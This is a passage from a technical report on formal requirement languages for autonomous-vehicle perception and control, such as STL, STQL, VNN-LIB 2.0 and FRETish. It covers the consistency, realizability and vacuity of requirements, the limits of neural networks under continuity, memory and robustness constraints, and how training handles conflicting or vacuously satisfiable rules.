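Other logics concentrate on the detector's output. According to *PerceMon* (2021), which describes a tool for monitoring perception systems, timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) adds a quantifier over the objects in a frame, and gives formulas access to each object's tracking number, class and confidence. Spatio-temporal quality logic (STQL) extends it with operations on bounding boxes, the rectangles that the detector draws around objects. Yang and Deshmukh, in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give its full grammar. A formula can compare the area of two boxes, measure an object's distance from the edge of the image, or store the current frame number and refer to it later. In simplified notation, a typical requirement is:

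G ∀i ((class(i) = pedestrian ∧ P(i) ≥ 0.8) → next (class(i) = pedestrian ∧ P(i) ≥ 0.6))

If the detector is fairly sure that object i is a pedestrian, it must recognise that object in the next frame with a confidence of at least 0.6. The rule needs an exception for people who walk out of the picture, which can be based on the object's distance from the image edge. Yang and Deshmukh show six consecutive frames of a street scene in which boxes around pedestrians disappear, partly because other objects hide the pedestrians. They report that monitors written in STQL detect such occlusions in advance.

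This requirement can be checked without ground truth, so a car can monitor it on the road. That also makes it weaker, because a detector that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a post never violates it.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) develops a related language, spatio-temporal perception logic, whose formulas cover streams of detected objects with boxes and three-dimensional volumes. Bensalem and colleagues consider TQTL narrower than their own logic, which can also describe planning, control and the car as a whole. But their logic has no satisfaction margin, so a violation by a centimetre counts the same as one by ten metres. Engineers therefore can't use its formulas directly as a training objective, as they can with STL. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems (Extended Abstract)* lists the missing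 margin and monitorability among the limitations.

A newer approach avoids explicit objects. Many robots act on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network turns an image. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) builds predicates from them. For example, "the gripper is holding an object" might be true if the embedding of the current image is close enough to that of a reference image. Temporal operators then combine such predicates, as in "if the gripper is holding an object, it will not drop it before reaching the deposit box". A predicate's meaning depends on the reference images, and different choices can change it noticeably. These predicates also complicate consistency checking, because a solver with no information about the network treats "holding" and "dropped" as independent and may return a trace in which both are true.

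### Languages for inputs and outputs

Network verifiers use a different kind of language, which describes inputs and outputs directly. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the second version of VNN-LIB, the common standard. A query declares one or more networks and lists assertions about their inputs and outputs. The solver then searches for inputs that make all the assertions true. To verify a requirement, engineers assert its negation, and a result of "unsat" means that no input violates the requirement.

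R1 gives an example. If the gap is 20 metres or less and the car is driving at 26 or below, the first command must bring the speed down to at most 18, because one more second of full braking can remove only another 8. If the network's inputs are d and v and its output is u, the query is:

0 ≤ d ≤ 20, 0 ≤ v ≤ 26, v + u > 18

An "unsat" result means the network's first command is always strong enough. To check the whole deadline, the query needs a second copy of the network, whose input speed is v + u. VNN-LIB has no temporal operators, so each further step needs another copy.

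Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output. Users who needed two copies had to merge them into one model file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed. In version 2.0, a query can declare that two networks are equal, or that they have the same structure but possibly different weights, which is useful after retraining. The solver can then reuse results from one copy for the other. Two equal copies also let a query express perturbation robustness, with the conditions that each pixel differs by at most δ between the two inputs and that the outputs differ. For a small 28-by-28-pixel image, this takes 1,568 input comparisons.

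Version 2.0 also makes users declare a number type. Deployed networks calculate with rounded numbers, but many solvers assume exact arithmetic. Roy and colleagues therefore introduce a type called "real", which users choose to explicitly permit exact arithmetic and accept that the verdict may be wrong for the deployed network. This could matter for R1, because at a speed of 26 the car needs exactly full braking. The standard still relies on ONNX, the usual file format for networks, which has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any such format must define and base their language on that list. They checked the result with the proof assistant Agda.

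The numbers inside the query cause another difficulty, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the embedding gap. Networks rarely take metres and metres per second as inputs. Suppose the car's network takes x₀ = d/100 and x₁ = v/40, and returns a number y between 0 and 1 that stands for the command u = 11y − 8. The query becomes:

0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.2, 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.65, 40x₁ + 11y > 26

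This is correct, but few reviewers would recognise R1 in it. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a language in which engineers declare the network, write the conversion as a function and state the property in the original units. A compiler then translates this one specification for training, for a network verifier and for an interactive prover such as Agda. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes Vehicle as the only attempt so far to support this translation in a programming language.

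### What expressiveness costs

| Language | What formulas can refer to | What tools can do automatically |
|---|---|---|
| STL with time limits | Fixed signals over time | Check consistency and vacuity; monitor with a margin |
| FOCETA logic | Any number of facts, past and present | Test and monitor |
| STQL | Objects and boxes in video frames | Monitor |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | Inputs, outputs and inner values of networks | Search for an input that violates the requirement |

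The FOCETA logic is the most expressive, but it allows the least automatic checking, because satisfiability is undecidable for first-order logic even without temporal operators. Bensalem and colleagues give up complete automatic verification so that they can write formulas about data, and they rely instead on testing and monitoring, which provide weaker guarantees.

Engineers can recover the consistency check by limiting the number of objects. With at most 20 real pedestrians and 30 detected ones, a tool can replace "for every" and "for some" with plain "and" and "or". The detection requirement φ₁ then contains 600 distance comparisons per frame, or 180,000 for ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second. A conflict found with 20 pedestrians is also a conflict in the original requirements if scenes with 20 pedestrians can occur. A "sat" result does not establish that the requirements are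 consistent for scenes with more pedestrians.

Even monitoring cannot check every requirement. φ₁ needs ground truth, so it can be monitored in a simulator but not on the road. Formula (4) quantifies over all possible images, but a monitor checks only one image at a time. Only a network verifier can determine whether such a formula holds, and verifiers represent pedestrians only through the numbers that the network outputs.

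Two requirements that no trace satisfies together can still each hold in half of all runs, so whether they conflict depends on their probability targets. They cannot each hold in 95% of runs, because then both would hold together in at least 90%. A set of fewer than 20 requirements, each with a target of 95%, is contradictory if no trace satisfies them all. An ordinary consistency check is therefore still useful for small sets with high targets. This argument fails for a realizability check, because the inputs that cause the conflict may be rare.

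### Specifying the system or the component

Sanjit Seshia and colleagues conclude that engineers should specify the whole system, because "pedestrian" has no formal definition. Sogokon and colleagues show that a minimum distance from obstacles is easy to write in STL, and this requirement doesn't need a definition of how obstacles look. The specification must then include assumptions about the surroundings, because other drivers can cause collisions that the car cannot avoid. Sogokon and colleagues credit Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia with this point about assumptions.

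*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) gives an example with two rules. The car must stop in front of the crossing if a pedestrian is really there, and must not stop there otherwise. Neither rule mentions the detector, but together they cover missed pedestrians and false alarms. The paper then uses the detector's measured error rates to calculate how likely the car is to satisfy the rules.

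Bensalem and colleagues write requirements for components directly. This helps a supplier who delivers only the detector and needs to know what it has to achieve. Yang and Deshmukh hope their logic will become a common language between such suppliers and car makers. Component requirements also help locate faults, because a failed system test doesn't show which component was at fault. However, someone has to guess the numbers. Nothing in φ₁ shows whether ε should be 10 centimetres or a metre, or whether a missed pedestrian at the far end of the car park matters.

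Engineers can avoid the guess by deriving the component requirement from the system requirement. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for an aircraft that taxis along the centre line of a taxiway. A network with 24 layers, TaxiNet, estimates from camera images how far the plane is from the line and how far it has turned away from it. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. The method is as follows:

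1. Model the controller and the plane's movement with finitely many states, leave out the network and the camera, and allow any estimate at any time.
2. Mark the states in which the plane breaks a safety rule.
3. Work backwards and mark every state from which the plane can reach a marked state without another estimate in between.
4. Forbid the estimates that can lead to a marked state.

The result is the weakest assumption, meaning that the whole system is safe exactly when the network satisfies it. The procedure resembles removing states in a realizability check, with the network's estimates in place of the controller's outputs.

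In the coarsest model, the distance from the line has three ranges (left, middle and right) and so does the heading. If the plane is on the right and pointing right, it must turn left at once. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates: right and pointing right, right and pointing straight, and middle and pointing right. In this situation, the network must therefore return one of these three estimates. It may get the position or the heading wrong by one range, but not both. Like φ₁, the formula has ground truth on its left side and the estimate on its right side, but here the tolerance comes from a calculation.

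The method also worked on finer models. With 303 possible estimates, the model of controller and plane had 92,709 states, and the program found an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds. A car or plane can use an assumption as a runtime monitor only if it refers to estimates alone, since the true position is unknown in operation, and this restriction makes the assumption stricter. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and calculated how often this monitor would raise an alarm. The probability of an alarm approached 1 over long runs, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. The system therefore needs a safe response to alarms, even though an alarm does not mean that the plane has left the taxiway.

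*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines requirements for the whole system with requirements for its components. The system requirement is that a car with automatic emergency braking keeps a minimum distance in a given percentage of cases, with a given confidence. Each component has a contract consisting of an assumption and a guarantee. The perception system must estimate the distance to the car ahead within a certain error, and it takes the median of the estimates from a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. When conditions suit both the radar and the laser, their manufacturers guarantee their accuracy. Vin and colleagues prove that the median is then accurate too, whatever the camera returns, so they only have to test the remaining conditions in simulation.

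If two contracts each hold with a probability of 99%, the guarantee for both together is only 98%, because their failure probabilities add up. The statistical method in *ScenicProver* needs 688 simulations without failure to show a probability of at least 99% with 99.9% confidence. Using proofs for some of the conditions gave a stronger result than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing.

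Proving that the component contracts imply the system requirement was the hardest step to automate. It involves rounding and products of variables, for which satisfiability is undecidable, so someone had to write the proof by hand in Lean 4. For a second case study, about a drone, the AI tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

A derived requirement is valid only for the controller it came from. TaxiNet's controller chooses between three commands using a few written rules, so the analysis could cover all of its behaviour. If the controller is also a neural network, the derivation needs a model of that network, and retraining the controller can change what the perception network has to achieve.

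## Requirements that a network cannot meet, and what training does with faulty ones

In a realizability check, the controller can be any rule that turns the inputs so far into a command. Neural networks are more restricted. A network's output usually changes continuously with its input, the network often receives only the current observation, and engineers may also require its output to stay the same under small perturbations. Each of these restrictions can make a realizable requirement impossible to meet for any network with that restriction, however long it is trained.

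### Continuity

Suppose a network receives a number x and returns a command u, with the requirement

u ≤ −1 for x ≤ 0, and u ≥ 1 for x > 0.

This requirement passes a realizability check, because a suitable command exists for every x. But no continuous function can meet it, and most networks are continuous because they combine only continuous functions. If a continuous function's output is −1 or less at 0, it is still near −1 or lower just above 0, where it must be at least 1.

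A network can meet the requirement if it leaves a gap between the two conditions where any command is allowed. The gap's minimum width depends on the network's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the output can change per unit change in input. For the output to rise from −1 to 1, the gap must be at least 2/L wide, which is 0.02 for L = 100.

Without the gap, training can at best produce a steep network that fails only in a narrow band near 0, and random tests can easily miss that band. If the band is 0.02 wide and each test draws x between −10 and 10, a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it, and 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing it altogether.

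Adding a rule against needless braking, such as u ≥ 0 whenever the gap exceeds 20 metres, causes this problem in the running example. At a speed of 26 and a gap of 20 metres, R1 requires full braking, a command of −8, but at 20.01 metres the new rule forbids braking. If the network's command can change by at most 4 per metre of gap, the new rule should apply only from 22 metres.

A jump can also arise when no requirement mentions one. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to get round an obstacle in the middle of the road. The car should pass the obstacle on whichever side it is already on. In tests from random starting positions, a standard learning algorithm with a continuous network seemed to keep the car safe. The team then started the car on the centre line and 1 centimetre to either side of it. Near the centre,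 the network's steering command fell between left and right, so the car drove straight ahead and violated the safety constraint. A real robot with a continuous controller, moving at 0.3 metres per second, also passed the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the middle.

On the road, a continuous controller that always passes on the left is safe if there is enough room, so Zou and colleagues go too far in calling such violations inevitable for continuous controllers. One of their figures shows this kind of solution, but it takes longer routes, so training for reward discourages it. Their proof of impossibility assumes that the starting positions surround the obstacle and the goal region does not. Under a continuous controller, a ring of starting positions around the obstacle remains a closed loop as every point on it moves. The loop cannot end up entirely on one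 side of the obstacle unless part of it passes through the obstacle.

Their remedy is a network that outputs several candidate commands, each with a weight, and selects the one with the largest weight. The weights change continuously, but the selected command can jump when a different weight becomes the largest. The same can happen in networks that choose from a short list of commands, so whether the continuity limit applies depends on the design of the network's output.

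### Memory

Suppose a sensor reports a fault for a single step, and the car must then stand still for the next five steps and move off at the sixth. At both the third and sixth steps after the fault, the network receives the same input, a speed of zero and no fault. A network that receives only the current observation gives the same command both times, so it breaks one of the two rules. A controller with a counter can follow both, so the requirements pass a realizability check.

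Engineers can give the network the last six observations instead of one, but longer deadlines require more observations. At ten observations per second, a rule that covers the past minute needs about 600. Engineers can also add a timer as an input, keep the memory outside the network, or use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

*Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) takes the last approach for aerial vehicles that have to visit regions in a certain order. Each network is memoryless and steers the vehicle towards one region. An automaton records which part of the task is complete and selects the network that controls the vehicle. Before a flight, a program searches for a sequence of networks that completes the task from every allowed starting state. It calculates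 the set of states the vehicle could reach under a network, and accepts a switch only if the whole set arrives in the right region without leaving the permitted area. As with the reachable sets for plants, the calculated set is larger than the true one, so the program may reject a sequence that would work.

A network with access to the past can still fail to meet a requirement if training does not teach it to use that information. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, trained networks on five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robotic hand. In each task, a signal x had to reach 3 and later −3 while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after every visit to either target.

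Some networks received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, and another was recurrent. All were rewarded at each step with the satisfaction margin. Without the deadline, they performed about as well as the team's own method in only one of the five tasks, and with the deadline they performed substantially worse. An episode lasted at most 500 steps, so lack of information cannot explain the poor performance of the network that received 500 values.

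The difficulty is partly that the margin depends on the past. Under R1, a speed of 12 is a violation if the gap closed two seconds ago, but not if the road has been clear. Standard learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state, so if the network lacks that history, rewards for the same situation appear to vary at random.

The team's method translates the formula into an automaton that keeps a list of open deadlines, each with its own clock. The network receives this list as an extra input, and the reward depends on how much of the list is in an acceptable state. After 400,000 training steps, networks trained this way satisfied the harder version in all or nearly all test runs. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the list, because the reward was also different.

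The printed version of the harder specification contains a contradiction. The formula for "between −2 and 2" requires both x − 2 ≥ 0 and −(x + 2) ≥ 0, so x would have to be at least 2 and at most −2. The program presumably used the correct signs, since the networks met the requirement, but a consistency check on the printed formulas would return "unsat".

### Overlapping robustness regions

Perturbation robustness of radius r means that a network gives the same label to an input and every point within distance r of it. If two inputs 0.05 apart need different labels, the point halfway between them is 0.025 from each, so with a radius of 0.03 the network would have to give that point both labels. A network can be robust at both inputs and label them differently only if they are at least 2r apart, which is 0.06 here.

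Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close differently labelled images come to each other in four standard datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value:

| Dataset | Perturbation radius in typical experiments | Smallest distance between classes in the training set | Radius at which regions meet |
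|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The usual radii therefore cause no conflict in these datasets. However, the last two rows leave out one SVHN image that had more than one label and three pairs of duplicates in Restricted ImageNet that had different labels. No classifier can match all the labels on such examples, even without perturbations, so they amount to an inconsistent requirement set.

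Yang and colleagues also prove that separation is sufficient for a robust classifier to exist. Their classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and outputs the class with the lowest score. An image from the dataset has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Changing the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the lowest score. Each score has a Lipschitz constant L of 1/r, so it can rise by 2 only over a distance of at least 2/L, which is exactly the required separation of 2r.

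This proof covers the images in the dataset and does not show whether ordinary training will find such a classifier. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out another difficulty. An image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the rest of its own class.

Other kinds of data are less well separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 more datasets. Eight were fully separated, but the other five contained nearly identical inputs with different labels. In the worst of these, 32% of the examples had to be removed to separate the classes by even 0.00002. Most of these cases came from datasets whose features had been reduced to yes-or-no values, which can make two different situations look the same.

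Measurements on a dataset also overestimate the possible radius for a rule with a threshold. If a network must answer "brake" for gaps up to 20 metres and "don't brake" above that, inputs with different required answers can be arbitrarily close. No positive radius is therefore possible at the threshold, even if the training examples are a metre apart.

### What a solver can find before training

Engineers can look for all three problems before they train anything, by asking for two inputs or two histories that no network of the chosen kind can handle together:

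| Limit | Query | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Are there two inputs whose allowed outputs are further apart than L times the distance between the inputs? | The Lipschitz constant L |
| Memory | Are there two histories that end in the same observation but have no allowed command in common? | The signals that the network sees |
| Overlap | Are there two inputs less than 2r apart that need different labels? | The radius r, and labels given by formulas or a dataset |

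For the memory query, an "allowed" command is one after which a controller with full memory can still satisfy the requirements. A realizability check calculates these commands. The overlap query needs no solver when the labels come from a dataset, because a program can compare the examples directly. When people have labelled camera images by eye, direct comparison is the only option, because no formula defines the labels.

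A "sat" answer proves that no network of that kind can comply, while "unsat" is a weaker result. If the network has a single output and each input allows one unbroken range of values, "unsat" for the continuity query means that a suitable function with Lipschitz constant L exists. "Unsat" does not guarantee this if an input allows two separate ranges, such as steering hard left or hard right. "Left" can then be chosen for any two inputs, even if no continuous choice works for a whole ring of starting positions. None of these queries determines whether a network of a given size can represent the solution or whether training will find it.

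### Training on rules that conflict

If the requirements contradict each other, a solver returns "unsat", but a training program returns a network. To see what that network learns, consider a moment when the minimum-speed sign applies and the gap is short. R1 requires a speed of at most 10 and R2 requires at least 15. With the inputs held fixed, the satisfaction margins are 10 − v and v − 15, and the margin of the set is the smaller of the two:

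| Speed v | Margin of R1 | Margin of R2 | Margin of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 12.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 15 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The best score is −2.5, at a speed of 12.5, which breaks both rules. Either of the other speeds would comply with one rule, but the score would be worse because it reflects only the larger violation. The time limits do not change the result. The score for R1 depends on the lowest speed in the first three steps, and the score for R2 depends on the lowest speed in all six, so the car gets the best score if it slows to 12.5 by the third step and never goes below that.

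The plain margin also counts the gap, which produces a different mistake. As in the earlier cut-in example, a gap of 18 metres keeps R1's margin from falling below −2. The best score for the set is then −2, and every speed of 13 or more achieves it. A car at 30 gets the same score as a car at 13, so training does not favour the lower speed.

An unavoidable conflict also hides avoidable mistakes. The operator G scores a run by its smallest margin, so once one step has a margin of −2.5, the car can miss R1 by 2 at other steps without lowering its score.

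Another problem is that averaging the margin over many runs can favour a controller that violates the specification more often. Suppose one controller has a margin of 10 in half of its runs and −1 in the other half, while a second always has a margin of 1. The first has the higher average, 4.5 against 1, but it violates the specification half the time. Bozkurt and colleagues warn against maximising the expected margin for this reason, and instead maximise the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

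### Training on rules that can hold vacuously

At a single step, R1's margin is the larger of d − 20 and 10 − v. A car can get a margin of at most 10 by braking, because its speed cannot fall below zero, but it can get any margin by keeping far enough back. At a gap of 50 metres, the car's speed has no effect on the margin. At a gap of 19 metres and a speed of 25, the margin is −1, and the quickest way to raise it to zero is to widen the gap by a metre rather than to slow down by 15.

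Keeping back from other cars is often good driving, but a network that learns only to do this gets little practice in the braking it needs when another car cuts in. Training runs should therefore include cut-ins that the car cannot avoid.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, show the same shortcut in image recognition. They removed the labels from every handwritten 6 in MNIST and gave the network a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The table gives accuracy over all digits and, for images of a 6, how often the rule held and how often the network actually answered "6":

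| Training method | Accuracy | Rule holds | Answer is "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 98.9% | 97.7% |

Semantic loss and DL2 are earlier methods for turning a rule into a training objective. Both made the rule hold for more than 90% of the images, but only by training the network not to recognise a 9 in the rotated image. Neither network ever recognised a 6. The second column of figures alone would make both methods look successful.

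The new method rewrites the rule as "not a 9 when rotated, or a 6" and gives each half a weight. It adjusts the weights for each image during training so that the network does not settle immediately on the easier half. Once the weights converge, however, the objective is again the loss for the easier half. The shortcut is still a perfect solution, and the method only makes training less likely to end there. On a second set of handwritten digits, the network classified 75.2% of the sixes as "6".

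Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, studies the problem in reinforcement learning from temporal logic, in which a program learns by trial and error and a formula defines success. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and if it ever visits a square marked "act", it must later visit one marked "reset". One path to the goal visits both squares and another avoids "act". Both paths take eight moves, satisfy the formula with probability 1 and earn the same reward.

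To tell the two paths apart, Bacchiani applies the replacement test for vacuity to each, replacing "reset" with "false". The path that avoids "act" still satisfies the formula, so the reset rule had no effect on it. An agent's conditional vacuity score is the share of its successful runs in which this happens. An agent that always takes this path scores 1, and one that always takes the other scores 0. The formula itself is sound and would pass the usual vacuity check, because a path that triggers the rule exists, but the rule is vacuous for a trained agent that never takes that path.

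An agent may score high because the environment leaves it no choice, rather than because it took a shortcut. The audit therefore also calculates the lowest score that any sufficiently successful agent could get. If this minimum is high too, the fault lies in the environment or the formula, and more training will not help.

Bacchiani proves that weakening a rule, training again and comparing the results can be an invalid test of whether the rule influenced training. An agent that always satisfies the original rule also always satisfies the weaker one, so it can be a perfect solution to both training problems. If the two trained agents differ, the learning algorithm may have chosen different solutions from among equally good ones. An audit of 173 published specifications found related problems with this kind of test.

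One way to stop a controller from avoiding a requirement's trigger is to add a second requirement that makes the trigger occur. Bozkurt and colleagues' deadline applies only after x reaches a target. A controller could avoid the deadline by keeping x near zero, but another rule requires x to visit both targets. This works when the controller can bring about the trigger. If the trigger is an input, such as another car cutting in, the simulator has to produce it.

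A rule may also fail to affect training because its monitor never reports a violation. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to the task reward whenever a monitor detects a violation. One of its example rules, G(intersection → F green), requires that whenever the car enters an intersection, the light is eventually green. Since F has no deadline, the light could always turn green later, as a working traffic light does, so a car that drives through on red would receive no penalty.

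### Smoothing, weights and priorities

Smoothing the margin does not settle a conflict between requirements. It replaces the minimum and maximum in the margin with approximations that have useful gradients everywhere, so learning can take all steps into account, but if the two rules above count equally, the best speed is still 12.5. Smoothing is therefore the weakest version of the common argument that engineers can leave some conflicts for the training objective or the planner to settle.

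Smoothing can also give the wrong verdict. A common approximation for the largest of several numbers is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. If the car drives at 10.5 for three steps after the gap closes, R1 fails with a margin of −0.5. The smoothed value is −0.5 + ln 3, about +0.6, which looks like compliance. A sharper approximation reduces the error but brings back some of the abruptness that smoothing was meant to remove. Final tests should therefore use the exact margin.

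Weights let engineers specify which rule matters more, but their effect depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose the penalty is the sum of each rule's violation multiplied by its weight. With equal weights, every speed from 10 to 15 gives the same penalty. The best speed becomes 10 if R1's weight is even slightly larger, and 15 if R2's is. If the violations are squared, the best speed is a weighted average of 10 and 15. For example, if R1's weight is four times R2's, the car drives at 11 and breaks both rules.

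Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, add that suitable weights vary between traffic situations and that people easily misread them. They prefer a strict order of priority, in which a planner first minimises the violation of the most important rule, then uses the next rule to choose among the remaining options, and so on. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, like the badly parked car that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe. Avoiding a collision has the highest priority, and returning to the lane matters more than making progress. The best path therefore leaves the lane, passes the vehicle and comes back, even though another path gets further.

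In general, no single score can reproduce such an order exactly when violations are real numbers. Halder and colleagues therefore sort each violation into a limited number of levels and combine the levels into one number, giving the most important rule the most weight. With eight levels per rule, level 1 for R1 and level 7 for R2 give 1 × 8 + 7 = 15, while levels 2 and 0 give 16. The planner chooses the first option because a lower level for R1 outweighs any violation of R2. The drawback is that the planner ignores differences within a level.

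For R1 and R2, priorities work better than the combined margin. With R1 first, the car slows to 10 and breaks only R2. But the planner has to stop increasing R1's margin once R1 holds. Otherwise the car would stop completely, because R1's margin is largest at a speed of zero.

A fixed order can still be wrong in some situations. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* argues that a fixed order prevents trade-offs that depend on the context, and that these trade-offs should be explicit and adjustable. Suppose the car is travelling at 10.1 metres per second and violates R1 by only 0.1 metres per second. If R1 has priority, the car has to slow down further, even if traffic behind it makes that dangerous.

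The priority order can also create a requirement that a continuous network cannot meet. Suppose the sign applies, the car is driving at 15 and the gap stays constant. With R1 first, the car must slow to 10 within two seconds if the gap is 20 metres, but must stay at 15 or above if it is 20.01. A continuous controller cannot do this, because the car's lowest speed in those two seconds changes continuously with the gap and cannot jump from 10 to 15. Near the threshold, the car will drive at speeds in between and break both rules, which the priorities were supposed to prevent.

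Priorities and weights also leave the written requirements unchanged. R2 still requires the car to keep to the minimum speed, although the planner will break this rule whenever the gap is short. A reader would have to find the priority list to know this. If engineers instead write the exception into R2, with a range of gaps in which either speed is acceptable, they can run the consistency, vacuity and realizability checks on the rules the car will follow.

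## From English to formula: errors that a solver cannot see

Suppose someone mistypes d ≤ 20 in R1 as d ≤ 2. The car then has to slow down only when it is within two metres of the vehicle ahead, but the mistyped rule still passes every check that R1 passes by itself. A solver can compare formulas with each other and with a model of the plant, but not with what the engineer meant, because that is not in its input.

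### Templates and restricted English

Templates reduce the number of mistakes an engineer can make. In FRETish, the restricted English of NASA's tool FRET, a requirement has up to six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. When Mavridou and colleagues formalised the Lockheed Martin requirements, the combinations of scope, condition and timing gave 112 templates. The team needed only seven, and three quarters of their requirements used the simplest, "the component shall always satisfy the response".

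FRET translates each template into logic in a fixed way. The formula for "in this mode, once the condition triggers, always satisfy the response" fills more than a dozen printed lines, and few people would get it right by hand. The translation can also be wrong, so FRET's developers generate short traces with known verdicts for every template and test the formulas on them with a model checker. These tests exposed several discrepancies, which the developers corrected.

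Boilerplates, a similar idea, are sentence templates with gaps. Ontology-based boilerplates also restrict what may fill the gaps. The ontology lists the system's components, signals and states and how they relate, so a tool can reject a sentence that uses an undefined term.

An engineer can still choose the wrong template, and might easily write R1 in FRETish as "If gap <= 20 the car shall within 2 seconds satisfy speed <= 10". In the version that Mavridou and colleagues used, an "if" condition triggers only when it becomes true, or if it is true at the first step. If the car follows another at 18 metres for a minute, the FRETish sentence requires it to slow down only once. R1 applies at every step, so it requires a speed of 10 or less at least once in every three steps.

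### One autopilot requirement in four versions

The same distinction caused trouble with AP-003c, the Lockheed Martin requirement about roll hold. In English, if the roll angle is greater than 30 degrees at the time roll hold engages, the autopilot must set its target to 30 degrees on the same side. Mavridou and colleagues formalised it three times before they were satisfied:

- Version 1: if the angle exceeds 30 degrees and "roll hold mode engagement" is true, the autopilot shall immediately set the right target.
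- Version 2: the autopilot shall always satisfy "if the angle exceeds 30 degrees and roll hold mode engagement is true, the target is right".
- Version 3: when in roll hold mode, the autopilot shall immediately satisfy "if the angle exceeds 30 degrees, the target is right".

They found the problem with version 1 in FRET's simulator, where the user sets the variables by hand at each step and the tool shows whether the requirement holds. They made the condition true at two steps in a row but the target right only at the first. Version 1 held, because its condition had become true only once. They wanted the target to be right at both steps, so they wrote version 2, which fails on this trace. Then they noticed that the variable "roll hold mode engagement" left the timing unclear, so in version 3 they replaced it with a mode that has a beginning.

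Two short flights show how the versions differ. In both, roll hold comes on at step 2 and stays on until step 4, and "engagement" is true for as long as the mode is on:

| Version | Angle is 40 degrees throughout | Angle is 20 at step 2, then 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target must be right at step 2 | Target must be right at step 3 |
| 2 | At steps 2, 3 and 4 | At steps 3 and 4 |
| 3 | At step 2 | Never |

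Only version 3 fits the English on the right-hand flight, where the angle was below 30 when roll hold engaged. However, if "engagement" is true only at the step when the mode comes on, all three versions are equivalent. Whether they differ therefore depends on how "engagement" is defined, and none of the formulas includes that definition. With an ontology, the team might have had to settle this earlier. Some forms of STL also make the distinction explicit. STL-Bench, the dataset in *ReasonSTL* (2026), includes the predicates "rise" and "fall" for crossing a threshold.

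A realizability check could not have helped to choose among the versions, because the autopilot sets the target and can comply with any of them. Version 3 may also need revision, because it allows the autopilot to aim for 30 degrees at the first step and for something else at the next, and the English does not specify whether that is acceptable.

The model checker Kind 2 refuted version 3 because the model used the roll angle from the previous step. Version 4 then required the target to equal that angle, and Kind 2 proved it. But version 4 describes the model rather than the requirement. If the roll angle is 80 degrees both when roll hold engages and one step earlier, version 4 requires a target of 80, while the English requires 30. Mavridou and colleagues still attribute the failure to the model and count AP-003c as refuted. If they had reported version 4 as their result instead, a design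 fault would have appeared as a proved requirement.

### A red light within the last second

The preprint by Bensalem and colleagues has a similar mismatch in formula (5), the traffic rule for red lights. The comparison below is this report's own.

The English sentence in the preprint is that, if the car is not stopped, it has not sensed a red light within the last second. The printed formula has the condition t₁ − t₂ > 1, so it concerns a red light that the car sensed more than a second ago. In STL, the two rules differ by a single letter:

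- English: G(red → G[0,1] stopped)
- Printed formula, roughly: G(red → F[0,1] stopped)

Under the English rule, the car must already be standing when it senses the light and must stand for another second. Under the formula, it has a second in which to stop. Their verdicts differ on ordinary driving:

| Behaviour | English | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| The car senses a red light and stops 0.8 seconds later | Violated | Holds |
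| The car waits at the light and moves off half a second after it turns green | Violated | Holds |
| The car rolls through the red light but stops for an instant in every second | Violated | Holds |
| The car senses a red light and never stops | Violated | Violated |

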